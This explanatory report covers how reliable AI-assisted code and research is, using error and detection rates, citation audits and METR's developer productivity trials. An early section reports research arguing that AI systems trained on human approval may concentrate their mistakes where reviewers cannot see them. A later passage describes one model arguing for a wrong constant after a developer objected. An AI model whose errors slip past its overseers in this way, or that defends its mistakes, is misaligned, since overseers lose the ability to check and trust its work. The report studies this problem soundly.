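# Measured quality of AI-assisted software and research work, 2024 to 2026

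## What counts as an error and what it means to miss one

AI systems now write, or help to write, computer programs, court filings and research papers, and since 2024 a growing number of studies have measured how reliable the results are. Some look at AI-assisted work, which a person produces with an AI system's help and takes responsibility for, and others look at AI-generated work, which no person has edited. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow, in which 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to, but only 33% trusted the output and 46% distrusted it.

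Most AI-assisted work goes through some kind of check before it reaches its users. A colleague reads the code before it goes live, or a lawyer reads the brief before filing it. The practical question is how much of the work that passes these checks is still wrong.

Missed errors are a particular concern in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. One leading plan for making very capable AI safe is to hand a growing part of the safety research to AI systems, and it depends on people noticing bad work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the plan could fail even if no system intends to deceive anyone. Much alignment research consists of judgements on which human reviewers err systematically, so a mistaken finding that a new model is safe could survive review and lead a developer to release the model.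 Human researchers make such mistakes too, and in most fields later work exposes them, but in alignment that might happen only after the release. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about experimental alignment work, which resembles ordinary science, than about other kinds. Part of the handover has already begun. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built on the model Claude Opus 4.8 that devise training methods against faults such as deception and sycophancy. The best of these methods outperformed one-shot ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

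### Error rate, detection rate and escaped errors

Take N items of one kind, such as functions, references or whole papers. The error rate e is the share of items that contain at least one error before anyone checks them. The detection rate d is the share of existing errors that a given check finds. An escaped error is one that is still present after the check and that the checker accepts with the work. Suppose that no item holds more than one error, that the checker never rejects a sound item, and that every item with a detected error drops out. Then:

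errors found = N·e·d

errors escaped = N·e·(1 − d)

wrong share of accepted work = e(1 − d) / (1 − e·d)

The bottom of the last fraction is the share of items that remain once the checker has thrown out the bad ones.

Now let a reviewer go through 100 items and report 14 errors. Each row below fits that report.

| Error rate e | Detection rate d | Found | Escaped | Wrong share of the 86 accepted |
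|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 100% | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 70% | 14 | 6 | 7% |
| 28% | 50% | 14 | 14 | 16% |
| 56% | 25% | 14 | 42 | 49% |

A count of caught errors therefore cannot by itself give the error rate. Epidemiologists have the same problem with tests that miss some infected animals. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) notes that even the simplest model has three unknowns (the true rate of disease, the test's accuracy on infected subjects and its accuracy on uninfected ones) and only one observed number from which to estimate them. The same logic applies to reviewing, since *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence* (Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie, 2022) uses "test" to mean any method of classifying individuals.

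Rearranging the formulas gives escaped = found × (1 − d)/d. When the detection rate d is 50%, one error escapes for each one found, and at 25%, three do. For any fixed d, finding more errors therefore means that more have escaped. RIT's *Defect Removal Metrics*, a set of lecture slides for software engineers, likewise concludes that if testing finds many bugs, the finished product probably has many left.

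A short list of detected errors is no better as evidence of how many were missed. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to concentrate an AI system's remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If they are right, the error rate e and the detection rate d can fall together. For example, if e drops from 28% to 16% while d drops from 50% to 12.5%, someone reviewing 100 items finds 2 errors instead of 14 but still misses 14.

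The extreme case, in which d is zero, has occurred in practice. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, along with the automatic quality gate that was supposed to stop bad conversations. The gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When d is zero, any error rate fits the count. The gate missed the defects because it reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded rules. In a set of 220 conversations, an AI model that scored the transcripts wrote notes on suspected bugs in 125, but the gate did not use these notes, so they did not keep any bugs from escaping.

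Real checks also raise false alarms. Write s for the share of sound items that the check passes. The share of items it flags is then f = e·d + (1 − e)(1 − s), and solving for e gives

e = (f + s − 1) / (d + s − 1),

which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, the formula fails when d + s = 1, because the check then flags bad items no more often than good ones. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies it to "skills", add-on packages for AI agents. A scanner flagged 26.1% of them as vulnerable, meaning that they had a flaw an attacker could exploit. On a validation set of 200 it caught 52 of 63 vulnerable skills and passed 129 of 137 harmless ones. The corrected rate is 26.5%, almost the same, but only because two mistakes nearly cancel. Per 1,000 skills the scanner would miss about 46 vulnerable ones and flag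 about 43 harmless ones, so roughly 6% of the skills that passed would still be vulnerable.

False alarms matter most where errors are rare. Lewis and Torgerson describe a cattle herd in which about 1% of the animals have tuberculosis. A blood test catches 91% of infected animals and clears 96.5% of healthy ones, but an animal that tests positive has only a 20% chance of being infected.

Much work goes through several checks in a row. *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (Jones, 2011) gives detection rates of 38%, 40%, 35% and 42% for four ordinary stages of software testing. If the stages missed errors independently, 0.62 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.58, or about 14% of the errors, would survive all four. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because two checks with the same blind spot catch few more errors than one, and Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems with shared training data to have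 the same blind spots. Repairs can also add errors, which the simple formulas don't account for. Estimating d is a separate problem, with its own methods, such as planting errors on purpose.

### Deciding that an item is wrong

Every figure so far depends on a ground truth, an independent standard for judging an item right or wrong. The standards in use differ greatly in strength. From strongest to weakest, they are the existence of a cited work, formal proof, a test suite, and expert judgement.

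*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references, chosen because a reference either points to a real publication or does not. This check catches fabricated citations, which name a case or publication that does not exist, but misses misrepresented sources, which are real sources that an author cites for something they do not say.

For a formal proof, a person or an AI system writes both the theorem and the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program called the kernel checks each step. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), passing this check makes it mathematically certain that the proof establishes the formal statement, but does not ensure that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Such translation errors are common. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people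 translated 50 theorems into Lean and reviewed the results. Audits with two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, then found translation mistakes in 11 of the 50, so human review had missed errors in at least 22% of the statements.

People can also catch errors that an AI misses. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical learning theory, reports three wrong target statements that survived several rounds of an AI agent's own checking until a person constructed counterexamples. By October 2026, the public repository FormalConjectures had merged 511 corrections of this kind for 3,604 statements, or about 14 per 100. Like the 14 in the table, this figure includes only errors that someone has found.

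An automated grader scores code by running a fixed test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Many of the tests come from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base that a developer submits for review. OpenAI pointed out in a post on coding evaluations that the tests in a pull request validate one specific change, so they can reject a different solution that is also correct. Tests can also accept incorrect code. Gao and colleagues relay a finding that HumanEval, a popular set of Python exercises, has incorrect test cases and leaves much behaviour untested.

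Expert judgement covers what the other standards leave out, such as whether code is readable or whether an experiment supports its conclusion. In software the usual expert is the maintainer, a developer with authority to accept or refuse changes to a project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the AI-generated pull requests that had passed the test suite, even after a correction for noise in the maintainers' own decisions. Experts also raise false alarms. In one batch that Zhang and colleagues studied, reviewers reported 147 suspected problems, and a second, deliberately sceptical review confirmed 85 of them.

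Averaging over more reviewers reduces noise of that kind but not a bias that all the reviewers share, which is what worries Bowkis and colleagues. They distinguish crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree about the right answer, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. They place the decisive steps of alignment research among the fuzzy tasks that people judge badly.

### Errors per line, per paper or per task

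Suppose an AI system completes one task by changing ten files and 1,000 lines of code, and five of those lines, spread over two files, are wrong. The error rate is 0.5% per line, 20% per file and 100% per task. All three rates are correct, and an author can choose which to report. Rates per line can be especially misleading for AI-generated code, because a system that writes twice as many lines to do the same job, with the same number of errors, has half the error rate but causes the user just as many failures. Reviewers can also raise or lower almost any defect figure by choosing whether to count cosmetic flaws, which the RIT slides advise leaving out.

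The error rate for references depends heavily on whether one counts references or papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that in August 2025 about 0.39% of references in papers on the preprint server arXiv were hallucinated. The preprints in their sample average about 30 references, so if hallucinated references were spread at random, 1 − (1 − 0.0039)^30, or about 11% of papers, would contain at least one. The actual share is lower because hallucinated references cluster to some degree. Across the four collections in the study, the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points.

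Two audits can also report similar-looking rates and still disagree widely. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the audit by Zhao and colleagues with one by Topaz and colleagues. Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one of every 277 biomedical papers in early 2026, or 0.36% of papers. Zhao and colleagues put the rate in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, at 0.27% of references. At about 51 references per paper, that is some 14 fabricated references per 100 papers, whereas the Topaz figure implies roughly one per 200, so the two audits differ by a factor of more than 20. Part of the reason is probably that Topaz and colleagues verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number, while Zhao and colleagues measured the rise in titles that they could not match to any known work. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports a higher rate per paper than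 Topaz and colleagues, with at least one hallucinated reference in 2.59% of 2025 papers at computational linguistics conferences, up from 0.28% a year earlier.

### Three questions to put to any figure

A measured error rate depends on which models the researchers tested and when. Zhao and colleagues report that in experiments between 2023 and 2025, 19.9% to 91.4% of the citations AI models produced were hallucinated, and they attribute the range to differences between models and over time. The pull requests that METR examined came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, and stronger agents have appeared since. The date of the checker also matters, because a newer auditing model may find errors that an older one missed.

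Error rates for AI-assisted work need a human baseline, because people working without AI also make mistakes, even in the best journals. In the audit of the 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, seven of the published papers had left out an assumption, mostly a trivial one, without which the theorem as stated was false. Jones estimated in 2011, well before AI coding tools, that American software projects removed about 85% of their defects before delivery. References that match no known publication also existed before chatbots, so Zhao and colleagues count only the excess over the earlier level.

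How researchers make a comparison matters as much as the baseline they use. In a randomized trial, they assign people or tasks by chance to work with or without AI, so the two groups differ only in their use of AI, apart from luck. In an observational comparison, they take the groups as they find them. Zhao and colleagues, for example, report more hallucinated references in research fields whose writing shows more signs of AI use. This is consistent with AI causing the problem, but the fields may differ in other ways, such as how carefully researchers checked references before AI. Observational studies can seldom rule out such selection effects, which are distortions that arise because the people or items measured differ from those left out.

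Lewis and Torgerson advise considerable caution with accuracy figures from the makers of diagnostic tests. A test's accuracy depends on the population, so one that does well on laboratory samples may do worse on a farm, even if its maker reported the results honestly. A detection rate that a vendor measured on its own examples deserves the same caution. Zhang and colleagues work for Lumivate, the company whose quality gate missed all 23 defects, and their result is somewhat easier to believe because it reflects badly on their employer. Jones's 85% is a rare baseline from before AI, but he had a commercial interest because he ran a consultancy that measured software quality for paying clients.

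## Measuring whether AI makes developers faster

Developers can nearly always finish sooner by checking their work less, so studies of AI's effect on speed have to hold the quality of the finished work constant. Otherwise, developers may appear faster with AI only because they let more errors through. Researchers also can't observe how long the same developer would have taken on the same task without AI, because someone who has already solved a problem can't approach it fresh.

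A randomized trial avoids this problem by comparing many tasks instead of two versions of the same task. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has run two trials that randomly determined, for each task, whether a developer could use AI. In the first, from early 2025, AI made experienced developers slower, although they believed it had made them faster. The second found weak evidence that later tools saved time, but METR calls the data unreliable because too many developers refused to work without AI.

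### The steps of a task-level trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which has a five-step procedure.

1. Each developer lists real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, before knowing which of them AI may help with. Without a fixed list, developers with AI could pick tasks that suit it, or split one job into several small ones and appear to get more done.
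2. The developer forecasts how long each task will take with AI and without it. The forecast without AI serves as a measure of difficulty, so the analysis can correct for one group of tasks happening to be harder. The gap between the two forecasts records what the developer expects of AI before hindsight can colour it.
3. A simulated coin flip assigns each task to "AI allowed" or "AI forbidden". If developers chose for themselves, they would probably give AI the tasks it does best, and the comparison would flatter it.
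4. The developer does the work, records the screen and reports the time spent, including any time spent on repairs after a colleague has reviewed the pull request. The recordings guard against wrong times and forbidden use of AI. Counting the repairs means that nobody gains time by submitting careless work, at least where the reviewer notices.
5. The researchers compare the times in the two groups, adjusting for forecast difficulty.

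METR paid developers by the hour. A bonus for each finished task could have tempted them to lower their standards or split tasks into smaller pieces.

For the last step, Becker and colleagues use the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. The last term, ε, covers everything else that affects the time. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of 0.174 means 19% more time.

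Because the equation uses logarithms, it averages proportional changes and gives a short task as much weight as a long one. Suppose AI halves the time for a one-hour task and doubles it for a four-hour task. The two changes cancel, so the estimated effect is zero, even though the total time rises from 5 hours to 8.5. An employer who pays by the hour would care more about the total.

The trial also estimates the effect of being allowed to use AI, which differs a little from the effect of using it. In the screen recordings that METR labelled in detail, developers used no AI in 16.4% of the tasks where AI was allowed.

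### METR's 2025 trial

Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. The tasks took about two hours each. The developers worked in open-source repositories that they had contributed to for five years on average. These repositories had a mean of 1.1 million lines of code and strict rules for contributions. When developers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

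Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists forecasting a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists forecasting 38%. METR had described the trial to both groups and offered them money for accurate predictions.

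The 19% slowdown does not depend on how developers reported their time. On the tasks with usable recordings, recording length gives a slowdown of 25%, against 24% from the developers' own reports. Unfinished tasks did not cause the slowdown either, since developers who completed everything METR assigned them were slowed by 21%. About 12% of the pull requests were still unreviewed when the trial ended, so METR had to fill in their repair time. Even under extreme assumptions about that time in either direction, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

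The size of the measured slowdown depends on how the data are summarized. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's published data, finds that AI made developers 19% slower on the proportional measure but increased their total hours by 24%. The raw average time was 34% higher with AI, a figure METR also reported. Part of that 34% gap arose because random assignment happened to put longer tasks in the AI group. Those tasks were forecast to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others, and adjusting for that difference alone reduces the gap to about 22%.

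The evidence that AI slowed developers down at all is weaker than the headline result suggests. With only 16 developers, the interval depends on the statistical method. *Counting the Bandages* uses a small-sample method that gives −0.2% to +41.6% for the slowdown, which just includes zero. The data also can't show how often AI helped, because each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it. The results are compatible with AI having saved time on anywhere from 2.6% to 82.1% of the tasks.

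The gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured is better supported than the 19% slowdown itself. In a note on how it presented the trial, METR points out that the confidence interval for the slowdown comes close to zero but stays far from both the developers' forecasts and their later estimates. METR also expects the gap to recur in more settings than the 19% slowdown will.

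The trial provides less evidence about errors. Developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes on repairs after review when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they could not. That might mean that reviewers found more to correct in AI-assisted work, but the interval for the difference, −0.6 to +12.1 minutes, includes zero, and Becker and colleagues saw no obvious difference in the quality of the pull requests. They assume that the projects' strict reviews let few mistakes through, but they did not measure how many.

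### Why AI slowed these developers down

Developers in the AI group were free to ignore AI, so anyone who judged its usefulness correctly should not have been slowed down. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including over-optimism about AI. Developers who expect AI to help, and still believe afterward that it did, will keep using it on tasks where it slows them down. Some may also have accepted a slower pace because the work felt easier. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor.

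The other four explanations concern how well the tools suited the work. These developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and it slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and much of the knowledge needed to change them safely was not written down anywhere an AI model could read it. One developer mentioned an odd line of code that had to stay because of old data, but the model had no information about this.

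The last of the five is unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In the labelled recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. Part of the slowdown was therefore time spent checking. Less careful developers would have accepted more suggestions and finished sooner, but would probably have let more errors through.

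Becker and colleagues found evidence against six explanations for the slowdown. Developers who worked in similar editors with and without AI were still slowed by 24%, so an unfamiliar editor does not explain it. Developers used AI when it was forbidden in only 3 of 54 recordings. Most developers used models that were among the best at the time. Lack of practice is harder to rule out. The slowdown did not shrink over the first 50 hours of using Cursor, but the one developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial is too small for firm conclusions about any subgroup.

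Domenic Denicola, one of the sixteen developers, has described his experience of the slowdown. He maintains jsdom, a program of about a million lines that imitates much of a web browser, and did 19 tasks for the trial on weekends in March and April 2025, nine of them with AI. Cursor's agent did not follow the project's conventions even when neighbouring files contained many examples, so he kept correcting its output and rewriting his instructions. Even with good instructions, the agent would write three or four sound tests in a row and then make serious mistakes. On another task, Google's Gemini model kept adding a constant that is not in the web standard, and generated arguments for it when he objected.

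Denicola found some of this more fun than ordinary coding, because getting the agent to do all the work became a kind of game. He doubts that it was faster. On the tasks without AI, he sat down and wrote code for a project he knew well, and being recorded kept him from getting distracted. He also warns against drawing strong conclusions from single tasks. One task he expected to take 30 minutes took more than four hours with AI, but his forecasts for tasks without AI were sometimes far off too.

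He thinks the larger gains will come from running several agents at once and reviewing the work of one while the others continue. METR's trial could not measure this, since participants mostly worked on one task at a time. By the end of 2025, many developers were running several agents at once, which became one of the problems in METR's second trial.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

The second trial began in August 2025, when developers were taking up coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out whole tasks on their own. The results, which METR (2026) published in February 2026, cover 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI allowed, with an interval of −38% to +9%. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval of −15% to +9%.

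Both intervals include zero, so even taken at face value the data do not establish a saving. The estimates also fit poorly with the explanations from the first trial, which imply that AI should help more on smaller and younger projects. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including some of that kind, but their estimated saving is the smaller of the two. The intervals are wide enough that this difference may be due to chance.

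METR's main concern is selection bias in which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse. The trial most likely understates how much AI speeds up developers, because the missing people and tasks were those that developers expected AI to help most.

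Some invented numbers show how large the bias can be. Suppose developers withhold a share w of their tasks, that AI saves a fraction m of the time on the tasks they submit and a fraction h on those they withhold, and that all tasks would take equally long without AI. Then

true saving = (1 − w)·m + w·h

If developers withhold 30% of their tasks from a trial, and AI would save 60% of the time on those tasks but saves only 4% on the rest, the measured saving is 4% but the true saving is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 60%, or about 21%.

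The bias grows if the withheld tasks are long. One participant told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. If a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 4% and one such twenty-hour task, all ten take 38 hours without AI and about 19 with it, a saving of 49%. A trial that includes only the nine shorter tasks would measure a saving of 4%.

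Nobody knows the real values of w and h. METR's survey counted the developers who withheld tasks but not the tasks themselves, and any estimate of h relies on the kind of forecast that was badly wrong in the first trial. If AI would save only 10% on the withheld 30%, the true saving in the first example would be about 6%. Still, developers in the first trial had some sense of which tasks suited AI, even though they overrated it in general. The slowdown shrank steadily as the forecast saving grew, and it disappeared on tasks where they expected AI to save at least a third of the time. This supports METR's view that its second trial understates the saving, but doesn't show by how much.

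Other problems affect the tasks that did enter the trial. A developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while it runs has no obvious way to divide the time between them, and the error could go in either direction. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Some also said their finished work differed in quality between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Where that happened, the trial did not compare the time needed for the same result.

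METR concludes, mostly from conversations with participants, that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it considers its data only very weak evidence of how much. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, reports that some posts dropped this caution and presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

Each remedy that METR is considering has a drawback. Short, intensive and better-paid trials might persuade more developers to accept the rules, but they are expensive. If the researchers set the tasks, developers can't withhold any, but the tasks are no longer the developers' own. Randomizing by person, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing, removes the temptation to hold back particular tasks. But some developers would have to give up AI altogether, which would drive more of them away, and the trial would need more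 participants because differences in speed between developers would add noise to the comparison. A simpler safeguard for anyone repeating METR's design would be to have developers list and forecast the tasks they refuse to submit, so that at least w is known.

No published randomized trial seems to have measured working time with the stronger models released since then, as of autumn 2026. The existing measurements of AI's effect on developers' time are therefore for tools that are nearly a year old or older.

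### Why earlier trials found gains

Before METR's first trial, most experiments had found that AI made developers more productive. The two best known both tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the developer types. In the first, published in 2023, Peng and colleagues recruited developers through the freelance website Upwork and gave them all the same self-contained programming task, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Those with Copilot finished 56% faster, with an interval of 21% to 89%.

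The second study, by Cui and colleagues, combined field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports an overall increase of 26% in completed tasks among 4,867 developers, with the largest gains for the less experienced. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that weekly pull requests rose by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot, whereas METR sells no coding tools. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, counts METR's 2025 trial as the first independent randomized trial in the literature it covers.

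| Participants | Work | Tools | Outcome measured | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance developers (published 2023) | One set task, a simple web server | GitHub Copilot | Time | 56% less |
| 4,867 employees of three companies | Their usual work | GitHub Copilot | Completed tasks | 26% more |
| 16 open-source developers, early 2025 | Own tasks in projects they knew well | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Time | 19% more |
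| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | Own tasks | Later tools, including agents | Time | 18% less, unreliable |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | Own tasks in more varied projects | Later tools, including agents | Time | 4% less, unreliable |

The tasks are a more likely reason than the tools for the early trials' better results. Becker and colleagues class the models behind both Copilot studies as weaker than GPT-4 and the models in their own trial as at least its equal, so the tools can't explain the difference. Peng's participants wrote a basic web server from scratch and could see the tests it had to pass. Programs like this are common in AI models' training data, and the task didn't involve fitting new code in with older code, which was much of the work in METR's trial.

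Developers' experience may also explain part of the difference between Cui's 26% increase and METR's 19% slowdown. Both Copilot studies found larger gains for less experienced developers, and METR deliberately recruited people who knew their projects better than almost anyone. However, Cui's participants included experienced developers working on their own companies' code, so experience alone can't account for the difference.

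The choice of outcome matters at least as much. If tasks stayed the same size, completing 26% more of them in the same period would mean spending about 21% less time on each. But developers with AI may split their work into smaller pull requests, which would raise the count without any more work being done. In METR's trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast for a task, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Since the tasks also took 19% longer, they wrote nearly a quarter more lines per hour worked, so the same trial would have shown a gain if it had measured output in lines.

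These explanations are plausible, but no trial has tested them one at a time. Peng's study differs from METR's in its tasks, participants and tools, and Cui's also differs in its outcome measure. Not all the trials with easier conditions show a time saving. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers with AI were not significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a later skills test. If AI use weakens understanding in this way, it could also make developers worse at finding errors in the code they accept. Studies of releases and repositories address the separate questions of whether more code leads to more finished software and how much work that code takes to maintain.

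### How far to trust developers' own estimates

Trials are slow and costly, so most figures for the speed of AI-assisted work come from asking people. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or a closely related concept. A typical paper used about five. Even "task completion time" could mean measured minutes, a percentage estimated by the developer, or a score on an agreement scale.

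Wittig and colleagues sorted the results of 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity by whether they favoured AI. Of the results based on developers' perceptions, 71.1% favoured AI and 6.7% went against it. Of the objective results, 54.5% favoured AI and 14.3% went against it. The results differed even more depending on how papers reported them. When a paper only described a tendency, 81.5% of the results favoured AI, compared with 53.9% when it ran a statistical test.

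The difference between 71.1% and 54.5% does not measure how much people exaggerate, because the two groups of results come largely from different studies of different things, some papers contribute several results, and counting results by direction ignores their size. Wittig and colleagues call their tests exploratory for some of these reasons. They also identify a fault in many questionnaires that would produce such a pattern by itself. A developer who disagrees with the statement that an AI tool improved their productivity may mean that it had no effect or that it made things worse, so the survey can hardly record a loss.

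Checking self-reports directly requires estimated and measured gains from the same people. METR's first trial and Peng's experiment both collected these. In METR's trial, developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points. Peng's participants underestimated it, putting their gain at about 35% when the measured figure was 56%. One can't correct a survey by subtracting a fixed amount, because even the direction of the error changes with the setting.

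Nate Rush, one of the leaders of METR's first trial, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain why people misjudge the effect so badly. The trial's developers made forecasts for individual tasks that correlated reasonably well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they misjudged the difference that AI made, which they had never been able to observe because they did no task both ways.

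Honest answers to these questions can also mislead. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, the same people gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR attributes the difference to AI making some tasks so quick that people take on work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who builds an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week saves a lot of time, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project.

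Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed on two or more questions that AI had multiplied the value of their work at least tenfold. It could check public output from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change.

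AI companies use surveys like this to judge how much their models speed up their own research, which affects how soon the models might become dangerous. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR examined the subject again that November, after working with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Over the preceding year, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8).

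Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff estimates as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by as much. The second reason would hold even if every answer were accurate. If AI makes half of a job 12 times as fast and does not change the other half, the whole job is only about 1.8 times as fast.

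## Following the extra code to release and maintenance

A software company also gains less when AI speeds up only part of its work, because code that a developer writes faster still needs review, release and, later, repair. If those stages can't keep up, the extra code piles up or goes through with less checking.

To measure how much of the extra code reaches later stages, a researcher counts the output of each stage for the same developers over the same period and compares the increases. In the table below, a commit is a set of changes that a developer saves together, and a release is a version packaged for users.

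| Stage | What to count | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Lines, commits | AI may write longer code for the same job |
| Proposal | Pull requests | Developers can split one change into several |
| Review | Time to merge, share with human comments | A quick merge may mean an easy change or no check |
| Release | Versions published, tasks completed | Versions and tasks vary in size |
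| Use | Downloads, ratings | New products take time to find users |
| Repair | Reverts, bug fixes, incidents | Only faults that someone notices enter the count |

A study also needs to run long enough to count the releases and failures that follow from new code. Code written in March may ship in May and fail in August, so a study that ends in April would find an increase in code but not in releases, even if nothing was delaying releases.

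### Why a gain can shrink on the way

Suppose a team writes 100 pull requests a week and can review 120. With AI it writes 200 but can still review only 120, so its finished work rises by 20% instead of 100%. To merge all 200, it needs more reviewers or has to spend less time on each review.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, put this reasoning into a formula. If the output of one stage grows by a factor A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

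[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage's output depends on input from the previous stage. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily that input can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, for example, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by only 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by no more than 26%.

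In practice, developers would move some of their time to wherever work is piling up, so the formula probably overstates the loss. Demirer and colleagues chose the value 0.25 because it fits the shrinking gains in their data, so it isn't separate evidence that human review causes the shrinkage. Some of the extra code may just be wordier, or belong to experiments that nobody meant to release.

### How much of the extra code reached users

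This estimate uses data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools between 2022 and 2026. Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They did not compare adopters with apparent non-users from the same year because many were probably using AI privately.

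Developers who adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents supervised as they work, and autonomous agents) produced 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits, but only 30% more releases. Supervised agents alone raised pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

The number of new applications has risen sharply since mid-2025 on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, with a milder rise on Google Play and little change on SourceForge. But total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase on any of the four. A growing share of new applications failed to attract even a modest audience, either because they were poor or because users had not yet discovered them.

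These developers chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so just as they began a busy project. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity in the preceding 12 weeks and ran the same analysis on tools without AI. These steps reduce the selection effect but can't rule it out. Their data also leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies.

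*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers much of that missing part. The August 2026 version uses about 300 million work events, such as code changes, task updates and meetings, from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, supplied the data and checked the manuscript only for confidential information.

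Firms adopted AI at different times, which allows a staggered difference-in-differences comparison. This method takes the change in a firm's output after adoption and subtracts the change over the same months at firms that had not adopted AI. The result is the effect of AI if output in both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

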